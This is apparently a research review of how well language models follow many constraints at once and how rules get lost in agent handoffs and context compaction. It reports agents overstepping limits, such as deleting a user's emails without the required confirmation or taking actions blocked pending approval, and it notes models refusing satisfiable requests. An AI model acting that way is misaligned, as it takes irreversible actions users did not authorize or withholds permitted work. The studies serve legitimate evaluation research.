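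A model's score with one constraint poorly predicts its score with eight. With one constraint, three of the models below score within 1.3 points of each other.

| Per-constraint rate | 1 constraint | 5 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 80.2% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 61.3% | 53.8% | 42.4% |
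| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 49.7% | 24.5% | 14.4% |

Some of this spread comes from the test settings and from how models respond to hard requests. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 4,096 for the others. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second. GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable requests that it failed, and a refusal usually breaks most of the constraints.

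Vasileva also tested three ways to improve results, each on three models. Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference. Letting a model check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, typically let it handle one or two more constraints before the share of requests where it met every constraint fell below half. Taking the best of five helped only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because models tended to fail the same requests each time.

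### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures within a response are nearly independent, which would mean that multiplication alone explains the collapse. The averages seem inconsistent with this. Raising the pooled rate of 41% to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, but the observed rate is 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

One reason for the gap is that the average combines unequal models. If one model satisfies 80% of constraints and another satisfies none, their pooled rate is 40%, which gives a 0.07% chance of satisfying all eight. But the first model would satisfy all eight 17% of the time, so the average for the two would be more than 8%. Calculating the chance separately for each of Vasileva's 15 models and then averaging gives about 1.5%, three-quarters of it from GPT-5.5.

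Differences in difficulty between constraints can also widen the gap, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. A request with eight easy constraints may succeed often enough to raise the average, but if constraints are combined at random, requests with hard constraints cancel this out. Vasileva had to discard about 82% of her eight-constraint combinations as impossible, so the remaining ones weren't purely random, and some easy constraints may have appeared together more often than they would by chance.

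The remaining explanation is that failures occur together. Vasileva measured this with a correlation that is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The average over 601 pairs of constraints was +0.067. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks a sentence limit and usually an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

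Even a correlation as small as 0.067 can matter with eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. If every pair had this correlation, the estimate would rise from 1.5% to about 2.7% under a beta-binomial model, in which the AI model's success rate varies from one response to the next.

The published correlation probably also understates how much failures cluster in some models. For each pair, Vasileva took the median across models, so a few models with strongly linked failures hardly affect the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably one of them. The test required models to put the final answer between two tags and scored only the text between them. If the tags were missing, it scored the whole response, including any reasoning the model wrote first, which could break many constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

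Missing tags would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of constraints overall and every constraint in 39.4% of requests. Vasileva attributes this small difference to the tags, not to special skill at combining constraints. At eight constraints, the model satisfied 30.2% of them. If those successes fell in the same responses, the model could add up to two points to the average all-constraints rate.

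The low correlation is evidence against the theory that particular pairs of constraints interfere with each other. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05, so choosing more compatible pairs would not help much. But constraints do affect each other, since the per-constraint rate falls from about 72% to 29% at 12 constraints instead of staying constant. Failures can be almost independent in requests of a given length even though every constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the request gets longer.

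### Which constraints suffer most?

Vasileva found that structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, lost about 7.3% of their original success rate for each constraint added to a request. Lexical constraints, which concern particular words or letters, lost about 3.6%. In some examples, constraints that were almost equally easy on their own had very different results as more were added.

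| Constraint | Success rate alone | Average over requests of all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Use an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Use an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

If the supplier notice follows the same pattern, the ban on prices should hold up better than the three bullet points as the manager adds requirements.

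The order of the broader groups is less certain. Vasileva presented an earlier version, with 30 types of constraint and 14 models, at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In that version, compliance declined fastest for relational constraints, such as putting items in order from a set of comparisons. Relative to its baseline, it fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with lexical constraints. Lexical constraints declined slowly in both versions, but which group declines fastest seems to depend on the constraints and models tested.

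Vasileva attributes the ordering to the fact that some constraints need attention throughout the response while others need only one decision. She measured this by comparing full compliance with partial credit. If a constraint requires 50 words, a 48-word response fails it but gets a partial score of about 0.96. When models had to use every word only once, their average partial score was 78.6%, but they fully complied 28.4% of the time. When they had to include given words, the difference was two percentage points. Compliance tended to decline faster for constraints with larger differences, with a correlation of 0.58.

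She interprets a large difference as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it. This is plausible for counting words but less so for avoiding a letter. Most letters are infrequent in ordinary English, so a model that ignored the rule could still get a high partial score. Avoiding a letter also breaks the pattern, because it had one of the largest differences, 49 points, yet kept 95% of its baseline in requests with eight or more constraints.

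A separate set of 444 impossible requests tested which of two conflicting constraints models give up. When told to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone", models nearly always included the word. But when one constraint banned digits and another required them, they usually obeyed the ban. So models don't consistently favor requirements over prohibitions, or the reverse.

### Tests with hundreds of instructions

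Models do much better on some tests with far longer lists, because the instructions are simpler. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% and left out 160. Models also tended to favour instructions near the start of the list.

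That result is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. With very long lists, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

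Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents, and its results have not been peer reviewed. As Arize acknowledges, they also cover only one type of instruction, which is to include given words. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of given words but satisfies seven mixed constraints at once less than half the time, so the gain on this test doesn't mean models can now follow thousands of instructions of any kind. Including given words is one of the constraints that held up best in Vasileva's evaluation, and adding one word to a report rarely makes it harder to add another.

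In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once, using rules that were equally simple and didn't affect each other. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules, but only up to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Even for one model and one type of instruction, the limit depends on how often the model has to apply each rule.

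As constraints are added, perfect responses disappear while average compliance is still high. Kutomanov describes another 2026 experiment, by Eliav, that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every response from every model broke at least one, however the rules were formatted.

### Models with similar averages

Two models can satisfy almost the same share of constraints but have quite different rates of satisfying every constraint in a request. In Vasileva's evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite satisfied slightly more constraints than Claude 4.6 Opus but fully satisfied fewer requests.

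| Model | Per-constraint rate | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% |

Claude 4.6 Opus did better on shorter requests, where a perfect response was realistic. With five constraints, it satisfied 70.1% of them, compared with 61.3% for Flash-Lite. With 12, Flash-Lite satisfied 42.4% and Opus 23.5%, but neither was likely to satisfy all 12. These long requests still had a large effect on the per-constraint average, because a request with 12 constraints counts 12 times in that average and only once in the all-constraints average.

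The contrast between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5.4 Pro is larger. Llama almost never refused, and its mistakes were spread across many otherwise good responses. GPT-5.4 Pro's refusals lowered its per-constraint rate but had little effect on its number of perfect responses, since it would probably have made at least one mistake on most of the requests it refused.

The two rates sometimes agree. Harada and colleagues found that the models in ManyIFEval ranked in the same order on both. But the requests had at most ten constraints, all from a small set of simple types, which left less room for models to fail in different ways.

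The rates can rank models differently, so any comparison between benchmark scores and losses in delegation should use the same rate for both, on requests of similar length. IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints, so its scores are a weak guide to briefs that must include five or more.

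## Which kinds of constraint do models miss most often?

Some constraints are harder than others, however long the list. The supplier notice contains four kinds:

- quantitative constraints set a number or a limit, such as 150 words;
- formatting constraints set the layout or file format, such as bullet points;
- negative constraints rule something out, such as prices;
- conditional constraints apply only in some cases, such as the customs note for suppliers outside the EU.

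In a benchmark built from real agent instructions, models did worse on conditional constraints than on plainly stated ones. But the four kinds of constraint don't rank in the same order across benchmarks, partly because they overlap. For example, "exactly three bullet points" sets both a number and a format, and "never use bullet points" is both a formatting rule and a ban.

### Numbers and limits

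Models usually meet a quantitative constraint when the request has few others. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave ten models 306 requests about short videos, with constraints on the content, format, style or structure of the answer. Models kept to a required number of sentences 90% of the time in requests with at most three constraints, but only 70% of the time in requests with six or more. Compliance with exact sentence counts dropped even more in Vasileva's text-only evaluation.

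Strong models still sometimes break limits. GPT-5.4 satisfied 87.2% of the constraints in VCIFBench but satisfied every constraint in only 52.0% of requests. In three-quarters of the requests it failed, it broke one constraint. When Xu, Wu and Chang read the failed responses of the strongest models, they usually found a sensible answer with one narrow fault, such as going over a word limit or leaving out a required detail.

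Models often seem to miss length limits because the limits compete with required details. Some models exceeded a limit to fit the details in, while others dropped details to stay within it. A customs note could similarly push the supplier notice past 150 words. This explanation comes from reading responses, not from an experiment that varied the amount of required content.

Counting is also difficult in itself. GPT-4 was unreliable at it even when judging finished texts for ComplexBench. A model that is writing has to keep count while it decides what comes next.

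When Li and colleagues told models to think step by step before answering, scores on IFEval fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. The effect depended on the constraint. Reasoning helped models use the letter "q" six times or capitalise exactly 15 words, but it also led them to focus on the content and exceed the word limit.

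To find out why, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it chooses the next one. Models that had reasoned first gave less weight to the words that stated the constraints. This fits the idea that planning draws attention away from the constraints, but the lower attention could accompany the mistakes without causing them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller or larger today.

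How often a model meets each kind of constraint also depends on its training. *VerIF* trained a model on five types of constraint, including length and keywords, and its IFEval results improved most on the types covered in training. Its score for writing in a given language could not improve because the model already did this every time. A low success rate for word limits may therefore reflect a model's training as much as the difficulty of the task.

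### Formats

How often models satisfy formatting constraints varies widely between benchmarks. In VCIFBench, GPT-5.4 satisfied 92.5% of them, and the weakest model satisfied 47.1%. Models correctly produced CSV, a plain-text table with commas between the values, in 80% of requests with at most three constraints and 61% of requests with six or more. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five formatting constraints at once, and it satisfied 93.3% of them, about the same rate as GPT-5.4 in VCIFBench.

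Rates are much lower in *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on the long instructions that developers write for AI agents. The researchers collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub (including the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus) and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to resemble real ones. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. By their count, IFEval's prompts average 36 words and 1.5 constraints.

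GPT-4o then extracted the constraints from each instruction, and people checked the resulting list of 8,415. As in ComplexBench, programs and a language model both score the responses. The language model is GPT-4o, which may have had a small advantage because it was also one of the 15 models tested.

On average, the 15 models satisfied 57% of formatting constraints. GPT-4o satisfied 65.8%, far below the older GPT-4's result on FollowBench. GPT-4o is unlikely to be that much worse at formatting than GPT-4, so most of the gap probably comes from the instructions. Even an easy rule, such as how to mark file names, can be overlooked among 1,700 words.

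Qi and colleagues found that performance generally declined as instructions became longer. Above 6,000 words, models almost never satisfied every constraint. Performance also declined with the number of constraints, and longer instructions probably contain more of them, so the results don't separate the two causes.

Habit is another likely cause of formatting mistakes. Xu, Wu and Chang noticed that when a request set a persona or a tone, models tended to add greetings, labels or story-like openings, which made the answer sound more natural but broke rules about plain text or exact opening words. "Certainly, here is the notice for your supplier" is a mistake of this kind. Reasoning seems to help with some formats. In the examples Li and colleagues examined, it made models better at producing valid JSON (another data format) and wrapping an answer in quotation marks.

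### Prohibitions

How hard a ban is to follow depends mostly on what it bans. Vasileva's results showed that a single word is usually easy to avoid. Most words are unlikely to appear in a given short text anyway, so a model can obey the ban almost by chance.

Avoiding a banned letter is much harder. In Vasileva's evaluation, partial compliance was 49 points higher than full compliance, so models avoided the letter completely in at most 51% of responses. One likely reason is that a common letter appears in so many words that the model must repeatedly reject the word it would otherwise choose. Another is that models process text in chunks that are often whole words, so they have no direct access to the spelling. The evaluation did not test either explanation.

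A model told to avoid a topic, such as prices in the supplier notice, can leave out every obvious word and still bring the topic up. Xu, Wu and Chang found that models sometimes obeyed a ban on a word but brought back the excluded content through a paraphrase or a related idea, especially when they had to answer in another language.

In VCIFBench, models obeyed bans on content 35% of the time in requests with at most three constraints and 53% of the time in requests with six or more. Extra constraints are unlikely to make a ban easier to obey, so the samples may be tiny. With ten models, two requests would give 20 attempts, and seven passes would produce the 35% rate. The results also depend on GPT-5, which judged these constraints because a program can't reliably recognise a topic. In a sample of 630 verdicts, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 88.9% of the time.

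Models can be very reliable when a rule bans an action. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models as office agents. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some ordinary work, and then received a request that would break the rule. With the rule still in context, no model broke it in 189 runs. A larger experiment with five of the models also found no violations, with an upper confidence limit of 1.4% on the violation rate.

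Without the rule, the seven models still avoided the forbidden action 53% of the time, partly because four of the nine tasks involved actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. But adding the rule reduced violations from 47% to zero, so the rule itself had a large effect. Chen mainly studies what happens when a summary removes the rule, which is a different problem from disobeying a visible one.

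Agents don't always obey bans on actions so well. In AGENTIF, using a forbidden tool was one of the two most common tool-use mistakes. The difference is probably due to how prominent the ban was. Chen's agents had one rule to remember and a final request that clearly broke it, while AGENTIF's models had to find the ban among about a dozen constraints.

Models may also break a ban when it conflicts with something they have to include. Xu, Wu and Chang gave 100 impossible requests to the same ten models, and only 60 of the 1,000 responses pointed out the conflict. They also closely examined a smaller set of well-formed responses. Of the 25 that clearly favored either a requirement or a prohibition, 23 followed the requirement. Responses to Vasileva's impossible requests showed no such consistent preference.

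### Prohibitions in long conversations

Bans may also weaken as a conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, an agent investigated a fault in a web application and read a policy file early in the conversation. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five bans, such as never using bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, which a program checked against all eight rules.

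Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so a monitoring system that checked only for that number would have missed the decline.

Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models. Three of the four broke bans significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials, so not every model has this weakness.

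The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. In some trials, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. Across the trials, failures rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns had almost no separate effect. The longest conversations had about 35,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can accept, so the rules were still in the model's context when it broke them.

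Gamage attributes the failures to diluted attention, meaning that the model gives less weight to the policy as other text accumulates. To test whether the content of the added text mattered or only its length, Gamage compared descriptions of cloud tools with neutral padding of similar length in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The tool descriptions reduced compliance more in both. Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, so this control doesn't explain why bans failed more often than requirements in those models.

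At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A model that includes the incident number in every response leaves itself a series of examples to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable reminder, and one lapse creates a bad example. The final task also makes the number easier to include than bullet points are to avoid, because adding a number to a report takes one step, while a detailed report is where a model would normally use bullet points.

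All the rules concern wording or layout. Gamage argues that security rules, such as never revealing the names of internal servers, have the same structure, but acknowledges that the rate at which they weaken is untested. Models may follow a rule with obvious consequences more reliably than one about bullet points.

### Conditions and tools

AGENTIF classifies each constraint by whether the instruction states it in plain words, states it with a condition, or conveys it through an example that the model should imitate. It also classifies each constraint by whether it concerns formatting, meaning (such as tone or required information), or tool use.

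| Share of constraints satisfied | o1-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.8% | 58.0% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Conditional | 37.5% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 35.8% |
| Shown by example | 80.8% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 73.9% |
| Formatting | 66.1% | 65.8% | 59.3% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Meaning | 59.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
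| Tools | 43.2% | 43.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% | 43.1% |

All 15 models did best on constraints shown by example, and worse on conditional constraints than on plain ones. No model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score higher, but the gap between conditional and plain constraints is large.

A model that fails a conditional constraint may not detect that the condition holds, or may detect it and still break the rule. To separate these cases, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and removed the conditions, so that each rule always applied. Just over 30% of the failures then became successes. In those cases, the model could follow the rule but had apparently not detected that it applied.

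The four models satisfied an average of 37% of conditional constraints and 58% of plain ones. If 30% of the conditional failures became successes, the conditional rate would rise to about 56%, which is enough to explain most of the gap. Most of the remaining failures would then come from rules that were hard even without a condition. The estimate is rough, since rewording an instruction can turn some failures into successes by chance. A fair control would also reword failed plain constraints and count how many then succeeded.

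Reasoning does not seem to stop models from missing conditional constraints. Qi and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better overall, but DeepSeek-R1 did no better on conditional constraints than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning.

AGENTIF scores a conditional rule only when its condition is true, so it doesn't check whether a model wrongly applies the rule when the condition is false. ComplexBench has a stricter test that covers both cases, and GPT-4 rarely passed it when the conditions were nested several layers deep.

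FollowBench's situation category tests a related skill by adding background facts to requests. In 2023, GPT-4 handled 90% of requests with one added fact and 50% of those with five. Jiang and colleagues included maths and coding problems in this category, so the decline doesn't only reflect how well the model follows instructions.

When a condition determines which of two sets of rules applies, one mistake can cause several more. One VCIFBench request is for a description of a plant. If the plant is reviving, the answer should focus on its improvement and use the present continuous tense. If it is wilting, the answer should focus on its decline, emphasise visible damage with asterisks, and use no descriptive word more than twice. A model that mistakes a reviving plant for a wilting one can follow every rule for a wilting plant and still break the rules for a reviving one.

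ComplexBench builds this kind of cascade into its scoring. Xu, Wu and Chang observed it by reading responses, so they have no figure for how often it happens. Some models chose the wrong branch, while others answered both. The original mistake may also be visual, since the model has to recognise the plant's state before it can apply the rule. In the supplier notice, a model that misclassified Turkey as an EU member would leave out the customs note even if it interpreted the instruction correctly.

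Xu, Wu and Chang swapped the order of the two options in 26 requests to check whether models were really following the condition. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in both orders for 21 of them and GPT-5.4 for 17. GPT-5.4 was right in only one order for another four, which suggests that an option's position sometimes influenced its choice. Of two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-8B was right in both orders for only four requests and MiniCPM-o-4.5 for only two.

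About a quarter of AGENTIF's instructions also include rules about other rules, such as giving one constraint priority over another. Models generally did worst when such a rule required them to follow only one particular constraint. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model treats this as a conflict with the original constraints, but they did not test the idea.

Tool constraints specify which tools an agent may or must use, and how. Qi and colleagues examined 50 tool errors from each of four models. In most of these errors, the model used a forbidden tool or failed to use a required one. Less often, it gave the wrong tool name or invalid settings. Reasoning models were more likely to skip a required tool, perhaps because they relied on internal knowledge instead.

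The best model satisfied 59.8% of all constraints and the worst satisfied 44.3%, but on tool constraints they scored 43.2% and 41.8%. The overall score would therefore be almost no help in choosing between them for tool use.

### Does any ranking hold?

These results cover different models, tasks and request lengths, so small gaps between rows mean little. "Short" requests in VCIFBench have at most three constraints, and "long" ones have at least six.

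| Kind | What the model had to do | Source and models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Keep to a number of sentences | Xu, Wu and Chang, 10 models, 2026 | 90% in short requests, 70% in long ones |
| Quantitative | Write an exact number of sentences | Vasileva, 15 models, 2026 | 54% over all lengths |
| Formatting | Follow formatting rules | Xu, Wu and Chang, GPT-5.4, 2026 | 92% |
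| Formatting | Follow formatting rules | Qi and colleagues, 15 models, 2025 | 57% |
| Formatting | Follow five formatting rules | Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4, 2023 (history) | 93% |
| Negative | Leave out a word | Vasileva, 15 models, 2026 | 90% over all lengths |
| Negative | Leave out a letter | Vasileva, 15 models, 2026 | At most 51% |
| Negative | Leave out a topic or detail | Xu, Wu and Chang, 10 models, 2026 | 35% in short requests, 53% in long ones |
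| Negative | Avoid bullet points | Gamage, Mistral Large 3, 2026 | 73% at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 |
| Negative | Avoid an action | Chen, 7 models, 2026 | 100% |
| Conditional | Follow a rule whose condition holds | Qi and colleagues, 15 models, 2025 | 36% |
| Conditional | Choose the right branch in both orders | Xu, Wu and Chang, GPT-5.4, 2026 | 65% of pairs |
| Conditional | Answer every version of a layered condition | Wen and colleagues, GPT-4, 2024 (history) | 15% of groups |

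Adding a condition makes a rule harder to follow. This is the best-supported pattern because it appeared in every model tested in AGENTIF and has a partly tested explanation. Prohibitions have no typical rate, since their rates range from 33% to 100%, a wider spread than the gap between any two kinds of constraint.

Models also seem to miss content constraints more often than formatting ones, though this pattern is weaker. In both FollowBench and VCIFBench, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5.4 did better on formatting and style than on content. In VCIFBench, all ten models scored lowest on content, but these constraints also require a model to understand the video. In AGENTIF, which involves no video, models scored only 1.5 points higher on formatting than on meaning on average, and five of the 15 models scored higher on meaning.

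Benchmarks rank constraint types differently partly because they define them differently. Constraints shown by example are the easiest kind in AGENTIF, where the examples illustrate the desired output. They were the hardest kind for GPT-4 in FollowBench's longest requests, at 42.5%, because some of the examples there are designed to mislead. IFEval gives length its own group, but VCIFBench and FollowBench classify length limits as formatting, so their formatting rates also reflect counting mistakes.

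Benchmarks also don't match difficulty across kinds of constraint. If a benchmark includes a hard ban and an easy format rule, bans will look harder to follow even if they aren't in general. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of IFBench's constraints seem unnatural, so a low compliance rate may reflect an odd rule.

Vasileva and Gamage reached opposite results on requirements and bans. In Vasileva's evaluation, bans on a given word held up better than requirements to include given words as other constraints accumulated. In Gamage's trials, the requirements held and the bans failed. Default compliance can explain much of this. A given word seldom appears unprompted, but an incident report usually has bullet points, so Gamage's ban on them goes against what the model does by default.

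A fairer comparison would measure how many failures the rule prevents. Let *c* again be the compliance rate with the rule and *d* the default rate. If stating the rule never turns a success into a failure, the share of failures it prevents is

*g* = (*c* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

For Chen's forbidden actions, *c* is 100% and *d* is 53%, so the rules prevented every failure. For Gemma's Taboo game, *c* is 91.2% and *d* is 34.0%, so the list of forbidden words prevented about 87% of failures. If models avoided a rare word 95% of the time by default and 98% when told to, that ban would have a higher raw score than Gemma's but would prevent only 60% of failures. Most benchmarks don't test models without the rule, so their rankings can't be corrected this way.

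## Which requirements are lost when one model writes a brief for another?

When a model passes on a task, it usually includes the facts the next model needs, but it less reliably includes the rules about how to use them, such as "don't tell the client" or "wait for approval". Researchers have measured this in short handoffs between agents, in handoffs written under pressure to get a job done, and in the summaries agents write for themselves during compaction. None of these studies tested an ordinary brief with a word limit, a format and a ban, so any comparison with benchmark results is incomplete.

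### Facts and the restrictions on their use

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent hands information to another. A typical scenario has one fact the next agent needs, some sensitive background, and two restrictions. For example, someone can't attend a meeting because they are seeing an immigration lawyer, but the coordinator should hear only that they are unavailable.

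Of the 72 restrictions, 24 limit who may learn something and 24 forbid a particular disclosure. Another 14 mark a claim as unconfirmed, and 10 mark information as shared in private. None sets a length or format.

A language model judge compared each handoff with the original and graded every fact and restriction on a four-level scale.

| Grade | Score | What might become of "do not mention the lawyer's appointment" |
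|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 1 | The same instruction |
| Paraphrased | 0.75 | "Leave the legal meeting out of the note" |
| Weakened | 0.35 | "Use discretion" |
| Absent | 0 | Nothing |

The score for a handoff is the average over its restrictions, so a handoff that paraphrases one of two restrictions and omits the other scores 0.375. A score of 0.58 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of restrictions survived. The judge was right on 92 of 100 items that people had also graded.

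| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoffs | Restrictions, 40-word cap | Restrictions, 25-word cap | Facts, 25-word cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The paper's headline scores for restrictions are about 0.80 in free summaries and 0.57 with a 25-word cap, which are close to DeepSeek's scores. GPT-5-mini scored 0.98 in free summaries, so a model with enough room can pass on nearly every restriction. With the 25-word cap, the three models left out between 25% and 39% of restrictions entirely, but they didn't leave out any facts.

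The design partly explains why so many facts survived. Most scenarios have only one necessary fact, and a handoff would be useless without it, so almost any sensible handoff would include it. Because nearly every fact survives, fact scores vary too little for their correlation with restriction scores to reveal much, although Wang, Goyal and colleagues emphasise that the two are almost uncorrelated across handoffs.

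The original exchanges average 29 words, so a 25-word cap leaves almost enough room to copy them. The models therefore lost restrictions mainly because of what they included, rather than for lack of space. An orchestrator that has read thousands of words has more to select from and could lose more restrictions. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues applied the same measure to 493 partly synthetic records from an existing privacy benchmark, restrictions scored only 0.28 under compression.

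### Still mentioned but no longer binding

Sun and colleagues studied requirements that block an action until someone resolves a problem, such as a missing approval. In each of 1,296 episodes, a reviewer with the full context first identified the problem correctly. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate model call chose an action without seeing the full policy. Later errors therefore can't have come from the reviewer misreading the problem.

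When the handoff copied the blocking condition directly, nothing was lost. In the other handoffs, the situation gave the writer a reason to play the condition down.

| Situation | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The handoff copies the condition directly | 0% | 0% |
| A deadline comes before the condition | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| The other agents seem to agree | 35.0% | 25.0% |
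| A similar case went ahead before | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| A plan is already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Others repeatedly call the matter low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| The next agent is left to sort out the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Sun and colleagues call the last situation ownership deferral. The handoff turns one person's duty to approve something into a check that the next agent might skip, and that agent can easily assume somebody else has dealt with it.

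The 76.7% includes handoffs that omitted or softened the condition. A breakdown that pools ownership deferral with four similar situations suggests that softening was common. Of the 600 handoffs in this breakdown, 43.7% counted as damaged, but only 14.8% had lost the statement that the action was blocked, and 32.8% had lost the mention of the missing prerequisite. Many damaged handoffs therefore still contained part of the condition, and a retention check that searched only for the word "approval" would pass them.

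The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so these percentages are not base rates for ordinary briefs. In a separate test, light summarisation damaged 25% of handoffs and led to no forbidden actions. The action rates also depend on the acting model's instructions, which required it to treat the handoff as authoritative and ignore mere caveats. A more cautious agent might have stopped more often.

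### When an agent briefs itself

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said that her email agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox of 460 emails and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13.

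The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways, so they are not independent tests. The instruction was missing in 75 sessions, but the agent left the emails alone by default in 47 of them, so much of the loss did not show in its behavior.

The main experiment used 15 "side constraints", which are instructions that should apply for a whole session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put one at a time into the first message of a very long conversation, had a compactor shorten the conversation, and checked whether the shortened version still contained the constraint. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but individual results ranged from 0% to 98%.

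That average depends heavily on which methods it includes. Two of the methods don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes words that seem unimportant, and both lost almost everything. Without these two, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, averaged about 50%. With one of its two prompts, it kept 98% of constraints in research sessions but 6.7% in ordinary chats.

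The compression was also severe. The open models typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860, and each long chat consisted of about 128 shorter ones joined together. In a tool-use setting with only 10,000 tokens, the best retention was about 90%. That setting is probably closer to an orchestrator writing a brief early in a task, before it has accumulated much context.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much higher retention in real coding sessions. They took 44 sessions with human users and extracted 269 constraints that still applied when compaction happened. The summaries preserved 81% of these constraints, or 75.5% according to a stricter second judge.

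The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the real coding sessions, many constraints described the software the agent was building, so the work was a reminder of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted constraints that had little to do with the surrounding conversation. Their judge also required the constraint to appear explicitly in the summary, while the judge for the coding sessions accepted one that was clearly implied. The studies also used different models, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

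Stronger models still lose requirements in realistic work. Salle and colleagues also asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch, with rules against copying the original, using the internet, and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Over all summaries in a run, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

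### Which kinds disappear?

The real coding sessions show the clearest difference between types of requirement. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, such as adding a button. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of rules about what to leave alone. The second judge also found the lowest loss for what to build and much higher losses for the other two.

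Another set of counts from the same sessions includes exact values, such as a number or a file path, which are most similar to a word limit. The set covers only constraints that became relevant again after compaction.

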